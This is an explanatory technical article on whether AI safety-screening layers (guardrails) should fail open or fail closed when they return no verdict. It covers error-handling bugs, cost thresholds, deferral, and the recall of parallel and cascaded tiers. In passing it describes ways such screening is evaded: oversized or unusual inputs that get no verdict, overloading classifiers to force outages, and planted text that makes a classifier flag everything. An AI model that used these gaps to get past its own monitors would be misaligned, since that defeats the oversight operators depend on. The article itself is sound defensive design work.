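# Fail-Open and Fail-Closed Behaviour in Tiered Safety Screening

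## What a screening layer can do when it has no verdict

A screening layer checks an input to an AI system, or an output from it, and decides whether it may proceed. Companies that run chatbots and other products built on language models put these layers around the model and often call them "guardrails". *Countermind* (Schwarz, 2025), a design for a many-layered defence, describes guardrails as external layers that block prompts or responses that break a predefined policy. Some layers match text against a list of forbidden phrases. Others use a classifier, which is a program trained to sort text or images into categories, or a language model instructed to grade the input or output.

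A screening layer can flag an input, clear it, or return no verdict because it failed, skipped the input or never received it. When there is no verdict, the system can fail open, which lets the input proceed, or fail closed, which stops it. Failing open lets some harmful inputs through, while failing closed turns away honest users. If nobody chooses between them, the result depends on how a programmer happened to write the error handling, and some very common programming habits lead to failing open.

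### How error handling turns no verdict into "clear"

Most programming languages let a program raise an exception when it encounters a problem, such as a malformed reply. The program then stops its normal sequence and jumps to a handler, a separate block of code written for such cases. The handler can try again, shut the program down, or do nothing.

The last of these is the dangerous one. *Top 25 Series Rank 15 Improper Check for Unusual or Exceptional Conditions*, an article from the security-training organisation SANS, gives a short Java example. A function looks up a person's role in a database and converts the entry to a number, where 0 means administrator, 1 user and 2 guest. The variable that holds the role starts at 0. If the entry is not a number, the conversion raises an exception, the handler contains only a comment that this shouldn't happen, and the function returns 0, which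 makes the person an administrator.

The same thing happens in screening code. Here a classifier returns a score, higher for inputs more likely to be harmful, and the program compares it with a threshold:

```
flagged = false

try:
    score = classifier.check(input, time_limit = 2 seconds)
    if score > threshold:
        flagged = true
on any error:
    write "screening error" to the log

if flagged:
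    stop(input)
else:
    let_proceed(input)
```

Suppose the classifier needs three seconds, but the time limit expires first. The program's handler writes a line to the log and leaves the variable `flagged` at its initial value, so the input proceeds as if the classifier had cleared it. Because `flagged` can only be true or false, it can't record the third possible outcome, that the classifier returned no verdict.

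It doesn't even take an exception. If the classifier returns "not a number", a special value that computers use for the result of an undefined calculation, the comparison with the threshold normally comes out false, no error appears, and the input proceeds. A repaired version gives the third outcome a name of its own and makes it the starting value:

```
verdict = NO_VERDICT

try:
    score = classifier.check(input, time_limit = 2 seconds)
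    if score > threshold:     verdict = FLAG
    if score <= threshold:    verdict = CLEAR
on any error:
    write "screening error" to the log

if verdict is CLEAR:          let_proceed(input)
else if verdict is FLAG:      stop(input)
else:                         apply_no_verdict_rule(input)
```

The two separate comparisons matter because "not a number" satisfies neither, so the verdict stays at its starting value. The last line puts the decision in one place, where an engineer can read it, change it and count how often it applies, but it does not by itself make the system fail closed. MITRE, the American non-profit that maintains a public catalogue of software weaknesses, advises that a program that must fail should fail closed. It also suggests that the failing part signal the problem to the next process, which then has a better chance of recovering.

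In April 2026, vulnerability databases listed a flaw in OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. According to Cybersecurity Help's *#VU125256 Not Failing Securely ('Failing Open') in OpenClaw* (2026), a user could install an untrusted plugin despite a failed security scan. A "failed scan" can mean one that found something bad or one that did not work. The record attributes the flaw to how the installer handled "a security scan failure", which suggests that the scan did not work and the installation could proceed without a verdict. Cybersecurity Help rates the risk as low and knows of no public exploit.

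### Where missing verdicts come from

Timeouts are only one of the causes. The table gives a plain example of each, with invented numbers, and what the surrounding program receives when it happens. (A token is the unit, often a few letters long, into which language models cut text.)

| Cause | Example | What the program receives |
|---|---|---|
| Timeout | A burst of traffic makes a two-second check take five | A timeout error |
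| Crash | The classifier runs out of memory halfway through a document | A broken connection |
| Exhausted quota | The operator has paid for 1,000 checks a minute, and this is the 1,001st | A refusal from the screening service |
| Unreadable classifier output | The classifier should answer "safe" or "unsafe" and writes a paragraph | A normal reply that the program cannot interpret |
| Size cap | The layer examines at most 10,000 tokens, and a user submits a contract of 40,000 | An error, or a verdict on the first quarter of the contract |
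| Unsupported file type | A text-only layer stands in front of a model that also accepts photographs | Often nothing, because no check ever started |
| Unmeasured configuration | A classifier tested only in English receives a message in Swahili | An ordinary "flag" or "clear" |

Error handling catches fewer of the failures further down the table. A timeout or a crash raises an error, which a careful programmer will handle. A size cap (the largest input, in tokens or bytes, that a layer will examine) may raise one too, but some programs simply cut the input to fit, and the verdict on the opening pages is then treated as a verdict on the whole. An unsupported file type may never be sent to the layer, in which case there is no error. Schwarz's design sends images, video and audio to a separate checking module, and he explicitly assumes that every request path ends there, with no side channels.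 An operator who adds an upload feature and forgets to route it through the module breaks that assumption without raising an error. *Countermind* is a proposal with an evaluation plan, so it has no figures on how often this would happen.

An unmeasured configuration is a combination of model, language, input type, length or setting in which nobody has tested the layer's error rates. It is a borderline case because the layer still returns a verdict. If the classifier has not been tested on Swahili, for example, the operator does not know how many harmful Swahili messages it clears, so a "clear" is poor grounds for letting a message through. The operator must decide whether to treat such a result as no verdict, and the software will not flag these cases because every reply looks normal.

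### Fallback, and why it only postpones the choice

Besides failing open or closed, a screening layer can fall back to another check, usually a weaker one, when the intended check gives no verdict. For example, if a language model times out, the layer might use a list of forbidden phrases instead. Fallback is attractive because it keeps the service running and still screens the input.

The second check can also fail to return a verdict, so however many fallbacks a system has, it must still fail open or fail closed after the last one. A fallback helps only if it does not share the fault that stopped the first check. If both checks have the same size cap, neither can screen the long contract, and whether it gets through depends on that final rule. Saylor Academy quotes a passage on the loss of the European rocket Ariane 501 in 1996. Its two navigation units ran the same software, which halted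 the processor when a software exception occurred, so both units were switched off although they were still healthy. The passage suggests that the computers could have continued to supply their best estimates instead. Stopping is not harmless in every system, since a rocket in flight needs its navigation, whereas a chatbot can usually decline one message.

An operator can choose separately for each layer whether it fails open or closed. The layer that screens inputs might fail open while the layer that screens the model's outputs fails closed. A question could then reach the model unscreened, but the user would not receive a reply that hadn't been checked.

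### How operators arrange tiers

Many systems screen inputs in tiers, which can be separate layers or one layer run at several settings. When two tiers judge the same hazard, the stricter one flags more inputs. With a scoring classifier, the tiers can differ only in their threshold, so an input that scores 0.5 is flagged at a threshold of 0.3 but not at 0.7. The effect of a missing verdict depends on how the system combines its tiers.

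In a parallel arrangement, every input goes to both tiers and a rule combines their verdicts. If the rule stops an input when either tier flags it, one tier can still stop inputs when the other breaks down. An operator might instead choose to stop an input only when both tiers flag it, so that fewer honest users are blocked. In that case, code that counts a missing verdict as "not flagged" will let everything through while one tier is down, whatever the other finds.

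In a cascade, a first check decides which inputs a second check receives. Operators usually do this to save money, running a cheap check on all the traffic and an expensive one only on the small part that looks suspicious. The second tier therefore has no verdict on most inputs, even when everything is working. When the first tier gives no verdict, the operator can send the input to the second tier, which could overload it during an outage, or let the input through unchecked.

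In a primary-and-fallback design, one tier (often the stricter) judges every input it can, and the other is used when the first gives no verdict. Factors like server load or document length then determine which tier judges an input, and these may have little to do with how dangerous the input is.

Lastly, the tiers can be different settings for different customers or requests. A company might use a threshold of 0.3 for a homework helper and 0.7 for a service used by doctors. This involves no failure, but a request can end up under the wrong setting, and a log entry of "clear" looks the same under both unless the log also records the tier. In all four arrangements, a looser tier can reduce how much the whole system catches, even though each component works as designed.

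### Safe, secure, open, closed

Engineers in different trades use "fail-safe" in conflicting ways, which causes misunderstandings. A "fail-safe" electric door lock opens when the power fails, so that people can get out of a burning building. A "fail-secure" lock stays shut, although people inside can typically still open the door by hand. In computer security, a "fail-safe" system usually does the opposite of a fail-safe lock and refuses access when something goes wrong.

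"Open" can mean opposite things. An open circuit breaker stops the current, while a fail-open filter lets traffic pass. Software engineers also use "circuit breaker" for a component that stops sending requests to a service that keeps failing, and they call it "open" when nothing goes through. If such a breaker sits in front of a classifier, both senses can apply at once. The breaker is open, so no input reaches the classifier, and the screening layer fails open, so every input reaches the model. "Fail closed" has the same sense for valves as for screening layers, since a valve that fails closed shuts when it loses power and stops the flow.

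### Where the principle comes from

Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder described the idea in 1975, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, as fail-safe defaults. A system should refuse access unless it finds a reason to grant it. Their argument was partly about which mistakes people notice. A fault in a mechanism that must explicitly grant permission tends to lock out legitimate users, who complain, while a fault in one that lists what is forbidden tends to let people in, which can go unnoticed for a long time.

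MITRE's *CWE-636*, submitted to the weakness catalogue in 2008, cites that paper and names the opposite practice: "Not Failing Securely ('Failing Open')". It covers any product that by design responds to an error by falling back to a state less secure than other available options, such as the weakest encryption. The definition therefore includes more than letting an unjudged input proceed. Falling back to a looser tier can also be failing open if the operator could have stopped the input or sent it to a stricter check. The entry attributes the weakness to a wish to "fail functional", which keeps administration and support costs down, and says that at the least it gives administrators a false sense of security.

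MITRE's example is a network switch, a device that uses a table of addresses to send each message only to the right recipient. When the table overflows, as it can under attack, the switch may revert to sending every message to everyone, including an eavesdropper. Traffic still flows, so an ordinary user has little reason to suspect anything. MITRE suggests limiting the number of table entries for each connection, so that one overloaded connection does not affect the others.

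Nobody can tell from the catalogues how common the weakness is. MITRE noted in 2008 that organisations rarely report design faults in public because such faults are hard to fix. By late August 2026 GCVE's *CWE-636*, a page in a public vulnerability database, listed 129 records, but the top one was an advisory that its publisher had withdrawn as a duplicate. That advisory also concerned OpenClaw, whose connector to the chat program Mattermost could "fall open" when the channel type was missing.

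The principle also appears in the non-profit OWASP's Top 10, the best-known list of web security risks. The 2025 edition ranks "Mishandling of Exceptional Conditions", which includes failing open, tenth (category A10) (OWASP, 2025). The ranking does not measure failing open alone, because MITRE's *OWASP Top Ten 2025 Category A10:2025* lists 24 weaknesses in the category, among them division by zero and error messages that leak sensitive information. Several of the others do describe the faulty screening code above, including handlers that catch every kind of error indiscriminately, errors that the program detects but does not act on, and unexpected return values.

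eSecurity Planet's *OWASP Top 10 2025 Released* correctly lists systems that "fail open" when they should deny access as an example of the category. CPO Magazine's summary instead lists "failure to open", which would describe a filter that stays shut.

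## When blocking an unjudged input costs less than passing it

An operator who must choose between failing open and failing closed does not know whether an unjudged input is harmful, and either choice can turn out to be a mistake. Decision theory has a standard way of handling this, which is to work out what each choice costs on average and take the cheaper one. The calculation needs three quantities:

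- q, the probability that an input is harmful, given that there is no verdict on it
- H, the cost of passing a harmful input
- B, the cost of blocking a harmless one

If the system passes the input, it makes a mistake with probability q, so passing costs qH on average. If it blocks the input, it makes a mistake only when the input is harmless, which has probability 1 − q, so blocking costs (1 − q)B on average. Blocking is cheaper when

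qH > (1 − q)B, which is the same as q > B/(B + H).

If passing a harmful input costs 100 times as much as blocking a harmless one, the system should block any input whose probability of being harmful is above 1/101, or about 1%. It should therefore block an input that is 98% likely to be harmless. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives the general form of this threshold and points out that it can be rational to refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate. In its example, refusing an honest payment costs the bank $20 because it annoys the customer, refusing a fraudulent one gains $20, approving an honest one earns 2% of the amount, and approving a fraudulent one loses all of it. The bank should therefore refuse a $100 payment if the probability of fraud is above about 15.5%, and a $1,000 payment if it is above about 3.8%.

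The costs need not be money, but they must all be measured from the same baseline. Elkan found inconsistent baselines in the published costs for a dataset on German bank loans. The cost was 1 for denying a loan to a good customer and 0 for denying one to a bad customer, although the bank's cash flow is the same in both cases. A screening operator makes a similar mistake by counting an honest user's fee as a gain when the input passes and again as a loss when the system blocks it. This double counting doubles B and moves the threshold in the example from 1% to 2%.

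People often argue for failing closed by comparing only H and B. *PolicyGuard* (2026), a design for a filter that stops programmers from sending confidential data to AI coding tools, blocks a prompt if its classifier takes longer than ten seconds, gives an unreadable answer or cannot be reached. The paper's reason is that a missed leak exposes data irreversibly, while a false alarm only inconveniences the developer. That may well be right, but H being larger than B only puts the threshold below 50%, so whether to block still depends on q.

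### How q changes the answer

In this example, H is still 100 times B, and 0.1% of all inputs are harmful. If failures happen at random, for example because a server restarts unpredictably, the unjudged inputs are a representative sample of all inputs, so q is also 0.1%. Among 100,000 unjudged inputs, 100 are harmful. Passing them all costs 100 × 100B = 10,000B, and blocking them all costs 99,900B, so failing open costs about a tenth as much as failing closed.

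Now suppose that harmful inputs are 20 times as likely to go unjudged as harmless ones. There are 999 harmless inputs for every harmful one, but the harmful one counts 20 times as heavily, so q is 20/(20 + 999), or about 2%. Of 100,000 unjudged inputs, about 1,960 are harmful. Passing all 100,000 costs about 196,000B and blocking them all costs about 98,000B, so failing closed costs half as much. Failing closed starts to cost less than failing open when harmful inputs are about ten times as likely as harmless ones to go unjudged.

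There are good reasons to expect some difference of this kind. A size cap produces missing verdicts only on long inputs, and a file-type restriction only on unusual files, so the unjudged inputs are not a random sample of the traffic. Someone who wants to get past a filter also has a reason to look for inputs it can't handle, whereas an honest user sends them by accident. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) lists several reasons why an input may look unlike a classifier's training data, including broken sensors, gradual change in the data, and examples built to mislead the classifier.

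Unjudged inputs can also be safer than average. If most documents above a size cap are contracts uploaded by lawyers, for example, long inputs may carry less risk, which strengthens the case for failing open. An operator can estimate q, the harmful share of unjudged inputs, by having people or a slower check judge a random sample afterwards, separately for each cause of failure. A sample of 1,000 would contain about one harmful input if q were 0.1% and about twenty if q were 2%.

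The value of q also depends on the policy. Once people learn that a service passes oversized documents unchecked, those who want to evade screening will send oversized documents. An operator who measures a low q while failing closed and switches to failing open may then see q rise.

A high q also affects how the operator should read a fallback check. Elkan proved a formula for correcting a classifier's probabilities when the share of positive cases changes but the cases themselves look the same. Suppose the fallback is a small classifier trained on equal numbers of harmful and harmless inputs, and it gives an input a 90% probability of being harmful. In ordinary traffic, where 0.1% of inputs are harmful, the corrected probability is only about 0.9%, just under the threshold. Among unjudged inputs with a q of 2%, it is about 15%, and the system should block. So a cut-off that suits ordinary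 traffic can be much too lax during the failures the fallback is meant to cover.

### Deferral as a third choice

The system can also defer the decision. It can queue the input until the layer recovers, send it to a human reviewer, or offer a restricted service, such as a chatbot that answers questions but cannot open files or send messages. If deferring an input costs D on average, deferral costs less than either passing or blocking when D is below both qH and (1 − q)B, that is, when q lies between D/H and 1 − D/B.

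With H at 100B and D at 0.5B, this band runs from q = 0.5% to q = 50%. If q is 0.1%, the system should still fail open, because passing costs 0.1B on average and deferring costs 0.5B. If q is 2%, deferring costs 0.5B, less than blocking (0.98B) or passing (2B). The band shrinks as D rises and disappears when D reaches about 0.99B.

Pattern recognition researchers have long studied this problem as the reject option. Chow (1957), who studied machines that read characters, gave separate weights to errors, rejections and correct recognitions, and Chow (1970) set out the cost model that later work builds on. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) explains that the classifier should decline to answer when the expected cost of its best answer exceeds the cost of declining. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) covers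 the two-class case where every error costs 1 and declining costs c. The classifier answers "yes" if the probability is above 1 − c, "no" if it is below c, and declines in between. For c = 0.2, it declines between 20% and 80%. The band for D uses the same rule with unequal costs for the two errors.

*A New Strategy of Cost-Free Learning in the Class Imbalance Problem* (2013) reproduces formulas that weight errors unequally and also let the penalty for declining to classify an input differ between classes. This suits screening, since delaying an honest user's message does some damage while delaying a harmful one does little or none.

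Chow's classifier examines the input and abstains when the answer is doubtful. A screening layer that has timed out provides no information about the input, so the operator has to estimate q from the record of similar failures. The two cases are more alike for unmeasured configurations. Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish ambiguity rejection, for inputs near the border between two classes, from novelty rejection, for inputs unlike the training data. A separate filter in front of the classifier can handle novelty rejection. For instance, a language detector could stop a Swahili message from reaching a classifier that nobody has tested on Swahili, and the system would record "no verdict" instead of an untrustworthy "clear". Such a filter works with any classifier and makes the reason for the missing verdict clear, but it often rejects the wrong inputs because it shares no information with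 the classifier.

Deferral has a weakness because D is rarely constant. One reviewer can easily handle one message an hour. But if a service receives 10,000 messages a minute and its classifier is down for ten minutes, the queue grows by 100,000 messages, which would take more than 800 hours to review at 30 seconds each. Deferral therefore works best for failures that affect a few inputs at a time, and operators still need a rule for inputs that nobody reviews in time.

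### Several layers in a row

The cost rule applies to each missing verdict, and the number of missing verdicts depends on how often the layers are working. Suppose an input must pass three layers, each up 99.9% of the time, and the layers fail independently. All three are up 99.7% of the time (0.999 × 0.999 × 0.999). For the remaining 0.3%, about 26 hours a year, the system either blocks inputs or passes them without complete screening, depending on its policy.

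If the layers share a cause of failure, such as a network connection, they will often fail together and the total will be less than 26 hours. Shared causes make backup copies less effective, though. Soldani, Nahi and colleagues (2026), in *6G*, describe a design from Rakuten Mobile, a Japanese operator, for mobile networks that AI agents help to run. They calculate that adding copies of a component cannot raise availability above that of the least available service on which all the copies depend. They add that independence is the assumption most likely to fail in practice, because the copies may share a software defect or receive the same faulty configuration. Ariane 501 lost both of its navigation units in this way.

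Even the figure of 99.9% can be misleading. Carrone (2016), in *Controls and Machine Protection Systems*, a paper on protecting particle accelerators from damage, points out that software doesn't wear out. All its faults are systematic, which means they come from mistakes in specification or design, and methods built for random breakdowns don't apply to them. If a document crashes a classifier, it will probably crash it on the next attempt too, so the layer is up 0% of the time for that document. Carrone advises limiting recovery attempts, for instance to three retries, and telling the people who can fix the problem. Redundant systems built from different parts are also less vulnerable to shared failures.

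### The case against failing closed everywhere

Failing closed improves effective recall (the share of all harmful inputs that the whole system stops), and several designers make it their default. Schwarz's *Countermind*, for example, rejects every request if the engine that applies its policies breaks down. The drawback is lost service. *Your Guardrail Is a Model Too* (2026), a blog post for software engineers, describes a typical case in which the main model runs normally all night, yet every request fails for forty minutes because the safety classifier in front of it has timed out. The post doesn't name a company or give figures on how often this happens.

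If a service stops whenever its classifier is overloaded, anyone who can overload the classifier can cause an outage like that deliberately. The blog post also cites research on a related attack, in which planted text caused a safety classifier to flag nearly every request that contained it. Failing open would not defend against this attack, because the classifier still returns a verdict, although an incorrect one.

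Failing closed can even reduce screening. After the filter has taken the whole product down a few times, somebody will propose switching it off, and during an outage that will sound reasonable. The three layers above were incomplete for about 26 hours a year. If the operator switches them off for two days, more traffic goes unscreened than if they had failed open all year. B doesn't include this effect because it covers only one blocked input at a time.

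The most serious objection to failing closed is that it can block protective actions. Some AI systems control equipment, and their screening layers check actions as well as text. If such a layer fails closed on everything, it also blocks the command that would stop a robot arm or disconnect a hacked computer. An attacker could then disable the screening layer first, and the fail-closed rule would block the response to the attack.

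### A policy for each hazard

These objections apply to using one policy for every hazard. An operator can instead apply the cost rule to each hazard separately, and the answers will differ. The table uses invented cost ratios and a q of 2% throughout. For the stop command, "harmful" means that the machine should have kept running.

| What the layer checks | H/B | Block if q is above | Choice at q = 2% |
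|---|---|---|---|
| A brainstorming chat, for insults | 5 | 17% | Fail open |
| Prompts to a coding assistant, for passwords | 100 | 1% | Fail closed |
| An AI agent's instruction to send money | 10,000 | 0.01% | Fail closed |
| A command to stop a machine | 0.001 | 99.9% | Fail open |

The general rule also covers the last row. Blocking a necessary stop may injure somebody, while passing an unnecessary one is only a nuisance, so B is much larger than H and the threshold is close to 100%.

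Soldani and colleagues specify such a policy for their safety gate, which screens the actions that AI agents propose to take on the network. If any part of the gate is unavailable, the gate fails closed by denying the action, and it logs this denial differently from a denial on the merits. It then defers the case to a queue for human review with a time limit. If the limit expires, the denial stands.

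The specification makes an exception for slowing traffic, isolating part of the network and revoking credentials, which remain available as containment measures while the gate is down. The operator approves these measures in advance and tests them on a simulated copy of the network. The stated reason for the exception is that an attacker could otherwise prevent containment by stalling the gate. Because revoking everybody's credentials would also be an effective attack, the specification limits how often and for how long the measures can run, and each use counts as an incident of the highest priority. Soldani and colleagues state that nobody has evaluated any of this, so although the design is careful, there are no results to show that it works.

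*AuthGuard-R* (2026), a design for robots that take instructions from a language model, makes a similar division. It rejects ordinary actions whenever a signature is invalid, information is out of date or the checking program fails, and acknowledges that this reduces availability. The robot may still take a set of emergency actions: stop moving, release a dangerous force, return to a marked safe position or call for a human. A separate policy sets narrow conditions for each. The paper also warns against letting the robot carry out the language model's raw command when the checking program crashes.

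### When nobody knows H

Most operators cannot put a number on the harm from a leaked password or a dangerous answer. Often they don't need to, because the rule only requires knowing whether q is above or below the threshold. They can also start from q and work out how large the harm must be to justify failing closed. With a q of 2%, failing closed is right if passing a harmful input (H) is more than about 50 times as bad as blocking a harmless one (B), and with a q of 0.1%, if it is more than about 1,000 times as bad. Many people who couldn't put a number on H could say whether it is more than 50 times B.

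Another option is to set a limit instead of a cost. Franc, Prusa and Voracek note that the cost of an error and the cost of declining may be measured in different units, such as injuries and hours of delay. They analyse a classifier that must keep the average cost of its errors under a limit while answering as many inputs as possible, and another that must answer a fixed share of inputs with as little error as possible. Both need the same kind of rule as Chow's model, which is to decline when the expected cost of an error is above some threshold. For inputs exactly at the threshold, the best rule may be to choose at random. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) similarly sets two limits on how much the classifier may reject.

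The random choice causes trouble in screening. Suppose a layer leaves 9,000 inputs unjudged because of server restarts, with a q of 0.1%, and 1,000 because of a size cap, with a q of 2%. The operator allows at most 0.2% of the unjudged inputs that it passes to be harmful. Passing everything would exceed the limit, at 0.29%. The operator can pass the most inputs within the limit by letting through all 9,000 from the restarts and a random half of the oversized ones. But a sender whose oversized input is blocked can submit it again for another chance of passing, so the operator would do better to fail closed on every oversized input and accept the extra blocking.

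A wrong estimate of q can make any of these rules give the wrong decision. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the probabilities contain errors, and proposed a separate threshold for each class. Operators should expect large errors in q, since harmful inputs are rare and unjudged ones rarer still. If the plausible range for q runs from 0.1% to 5% and the threshold is 1%, the operator can't tell whether to block or pass, and needs either a better sample or a deferral option with a low enough loss to be the best choice across most of the range.

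The rule fails if H is infinite, as people sometimes suggest for catastrophes. The threshold is then zero, so the system should block any input that has any chance of being harmful. No classifier is perfect, so that includes every input the classifier has cleared, and the service would have to close. An operator who keeps it running has in effect accepted a finite H. If 1 in 100,000 cleared inputs is harmful, letting them through makes sense only if H is at most about 100,000 times B. Even at that ratio, the system should fail closed whenever q is above 0.001%.

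## How a looser tier lowers what the whole system catches

The cost rule deals with one unjudged input at a time. An operator also needs to know how many harmful inputs the whole system stops, and two tiers together can stop fewer than the better tier's rate suggests. If one tier flags 95% of the harmful inputs it judges and the other flags 70%, the pair can catch anything from 49% to 98.5%, depending on how the operator connects the tiers, whether they make the same mistakes, and how often the better one returns no verdict.

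The stricter tier has a recall of 0.95, so it would flag 950 of 1,000 harmful inputs if it judged them all. The looser tier has a recall of 0.70 and would flag 700, all of which are among those 950. The stricter tier returns no verdict on a share u of the harmful inputs.

### When the stricter tier has gaps

If u is 4%, the stricter tier judges 960 harmful inputs and flags 95% of them, which is 912. What happens to the other 40 depends on the operator's rule. Failing open stops none of them, falling back to the looser tier stops 70% of them (28), and failing closed stops all 40. Dividing the totals by 1,000 gives the effective recall. With s for the stricter tier's recall and l for the looser tier's, the general formulas are:

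| Rule for unjudged inputs | Effective recall | u = 4% | u = 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail open | (1 − u)s | 0.912 | 0.665 |
| Fall back to the looser tier | (1 − u)s + ul | 0.940 | 0.875 |
| Fail closed | (1 − u)s + u | 0.952 | 0.965 |

When the stricter tier fails on 4% of inputs, falling back to the looser tier lowers the system's catch rate by only one percentage point compared with a stricter tier that never fails. The loss is u(s − l), where u is the stricter tier's failure rate and s and l are the shares of harmful inputs that the stricter and looser tiers catch. It grows in proportion to u and reaches 7.5 points at u = 30%. A system that fails open catches 66.5% of harmful inputs at that failure rate, less than the looser tier would catch alone. Once u exceeds about 26%, the operator of such a system would catch more by using the looser tier for everything.

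When a tier fails closed, effective recall rises as the tier breaks down. A tier that never returned a verdict would have an effective recall of 1, but it would block every input and nobody could use the service. Effective recall therefore means little without the share of harmless inputs that the system blocks. If the failures behind the 0.965 occur at random, the system also blocks 30% of harmless inputs.

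The fallback formula also applies to a service that runs the stricter setting for some requests and the looser setting for others. If 30% of harmful requests arrive under the looser setting, the service catches 87.5% of them, even though nothing has failed. If users can choose the setting, those with harmful requests have a reason to choose the looser one, which pushes the figure towards 70%.

### When the unjudged inputs are different

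These figures are based on the assumption that each tier's recall is the same on judged and unjudged inputs. Medical statisticians have studied the same problem in diagnostic tests, where recall is called sensitivity and some results are missing or unreadable. *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* (Stahlmann, Reitsma and Zapf, 2023) describes three patterns for unreadable results. They can occur at random, depend on whether the patient has the disease, or depend on the disease and also correlate with what the test would have shown.

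The formulas hold under the first pattern, which random server restarts produce in a screening layer. They also hold under the second, because u is the failure rate on harmful inputs only. If harmful inputs go unjudged more often than harmless ones, u is larger than the overall failure rate, but the stricter tier still flags 95% of the harmful inputs it does judge.

The third pattern breaks the assumption. Suppose the operator measured the recall of 0.95 on a test set that included long documents, with no time limit, and in live use the tier loses 30% of harmful inputs to timeouts. If those 30% include all the harmful inputs the tier would have missed, it flags every harmful input it still screens, and failing open gives a recall of 0.70 instead of 0.665. If the tier would have caught all of those 30%, failing open gives 0.65. The range is fairly narrow because the tier would have missed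 only 5% of harmful inputs without timeouts.

Fallback is more sensitive to the assumption, because its benefit comes entirely from the looser tier's recall on inputs that the stricter tier couldn't judge. These inputs are often long or unusual, and small classifiers tend to be weak on them. *GLiNER Guard* (2026), which presents a family of small screening models, reports that their remaining quality gap is mostly in long outputs, multilingual inputs and harder judgments about responses. *Exstill* (2026), a chip-design paper that describes current screening systems, reports that the move from short to long inputs was the hardest part of building one cascade. If the looser tier's recall falls to 0.40 on the inputs it receives through fallback, the system's recall at u = 30% is 0.785 instead of 0.875. An operator who used the looser tier's average recall would overestimate the system's catches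 by 90 per 1,000 harmful inputs.

### When both tiers judge the same input

A parallel arrangement stops an input when either tier flags it. In the example, the looser tier flags only inputs that the stricter tier also flags, so it adds nothing while the stricter tier is working, and the system catches 95%. When the stricter tier has no verdict, the looser one decides alone. The overall catch rate is therefore the same as for fallback, 94% at u = 4% and 87.5% at u = 30%.

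If the system stops an input only when both tiers flag it, it catches 70% of the inputs it should stop. If the code also counts a missing verdict as "not flagged", recall falls to (1 − u)l, where l is the original 70% and u is the share of verdicts that are missing. Recall is then 67.2% at u = 4% and 49% at u = 30%.

The example also assumes that the stricter tier flags everything the looser tier flags. This is true if the tiers are one classifier run at two thresholds on the same text, but it may not be true of two different classifiers. If the tiers err independently, the looser one flags 70% of the 50 inputs that the stricter one misses. The system then catches 98.5% if it stops inputs that either tier flags, and 66.5% (0.95 × 0.70) if it stops only inputs that both flag.

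When two tests must both be positive, their combined recall is the product of their recalls plus a covariance, according to *Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs*, a study of tests for an intestinal disease in sheep. The covariance measures how much more often the two tests catch the same cases than chance would predict. It is zero for independent tiers and 0.035 for the nested tiers, which raises 0.665 to 0.70. It can also be slightly negative if each tier tends to catch what the other misses. The lowest possible combined recall for these two tiers is 0.65, which occurs when no harmful input escapes both.

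Operators should check whether their tiers' verdicts are nested by looking for harmful inputs that the looser tier flags and the stricter one clears. If there are any, the verdicts aren't nested. This is a better check than the percentage of errors that overlap, which can't settle the matter alone. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) compared two kinds of safety classifier, found that only 23% of their errors overlapped, and concluded that they fail on different inputs. But the nested tiers in the example also share only 50 of their 300 misses, or 17%.

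Assuming that tests err independently can be just as misleading. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) uses data from 1,309 patients who took the same stool test for bowel cancer twice. A single test found nine of the ten cancers. If the errors had been independent, the two tests together should have found 99%. They still found only 90%, because both missed the same patient. Ten cancers are too few for a precise estimate, but a classifier that misreads a document once will probably misread it again.

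### When the looser tier is the gate

Now suppose the operator runs the tiers as a cascade, with the cheaper, looser one first. The stricter tier screens only the inputs that the looser one flags, and the system stops an input if both flag it.

The looser tier clears 300 of the 1,000 harmful inputs, and the stricter tier never receives them. The system can therefore catch at most 70%, even if the stricter tier is perfect. With nested verdicts it catches exactly 70%, since the stricter tier flags all 700 inputs it receives. If the tiers err independently, the stricter tier misses 5% of those 700 and the system catches 66.5%. A system that fails open at u = 30% also catches 66.5%, because in both systems 30% of harmful inputs proceed without the stricter tier's verdict.

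This arrangement catches the same share as running two tiers in parallel and requiring both to flag. The only difference is that the cascade skips the second verdict when it could no longer change the result. Swapping the order of the tiers wouldn't change recall either, but it would change the cost.

Viola and Jones (2001), in *Rapid Object Detection using a Boosted Cascade of Simple Features*, made cascades well known with a face detector that ran in real time on an ordinary computer. It examined millions of small windows cut from photographs, nearly all of which contained no face. A series of classifiers, each more complex than the last, judged each window, and the first to find no face ended the process. In a later journal article, Viola and Jones give the detection rate of the whole cascade as the product of the stages' rates:

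D = d₁ × d₂ × … × dₖ

If each of a cascade's ten stages detects 99% of the faces that reach it, the cascade detects about 90% of all faces. If one stage detects only 70% and the other nine still detect 99%, the cascade detects about 64%.

The condition about which faces count matters because a tier's recall on the inputs that reach it can differ from its recall on all inputs. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* explains that when two tests tend to agree, the second is more sensitive among patients who tested positive on the first and less sensitive among those who tested negative. In the nested example, the stricter tier would flag all the harmful inputs that the looser tier flags and 250 of the 300 (83%) that the looser tier clears. When the looser tier is used as a gate, the system misses those 250 because they never reach the stricter tier.

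### Why the first stage should over-flag

Later stages of a cascade can correct a false alarm from the first stage, but they cannot recover anything it misses. Viola and Jones therefore lowered the threshold of their first classifier until it kept every face in a validation set. It also kept 40% of the windows without a face, which is too many for a finished detector but still removed more than half of the later stages' work. They also note that adjusting the last stage cannot raise the detection rate above what the earlier stages allow.

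Ordinary training does not produce such a classifier, because it minimises total errors. If 0.1% of inputs are harmful, a first stage that clears everything is right 99.9% of the time. In *Fast and Robust Classification using Asymmetric AdaBoost and a Detector Cascade*, Viola and Jones changed the training so that a missed face counted for more than a false alarm. The resulting cascade produced about half as many false alarms as one from ordinary training at the same detection rate of 91%.

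Medicine has a similar rule. *Time for a diagnostic sea-change*, an article on tests for neglected tropical diseases, describes the usual practice of giving a highly sensitive test first, then a highly specific one to confirm the positives. Fanshawe and colleagues add that a first test with poor sensitivity harms the whole sequence even if the second is excellent.

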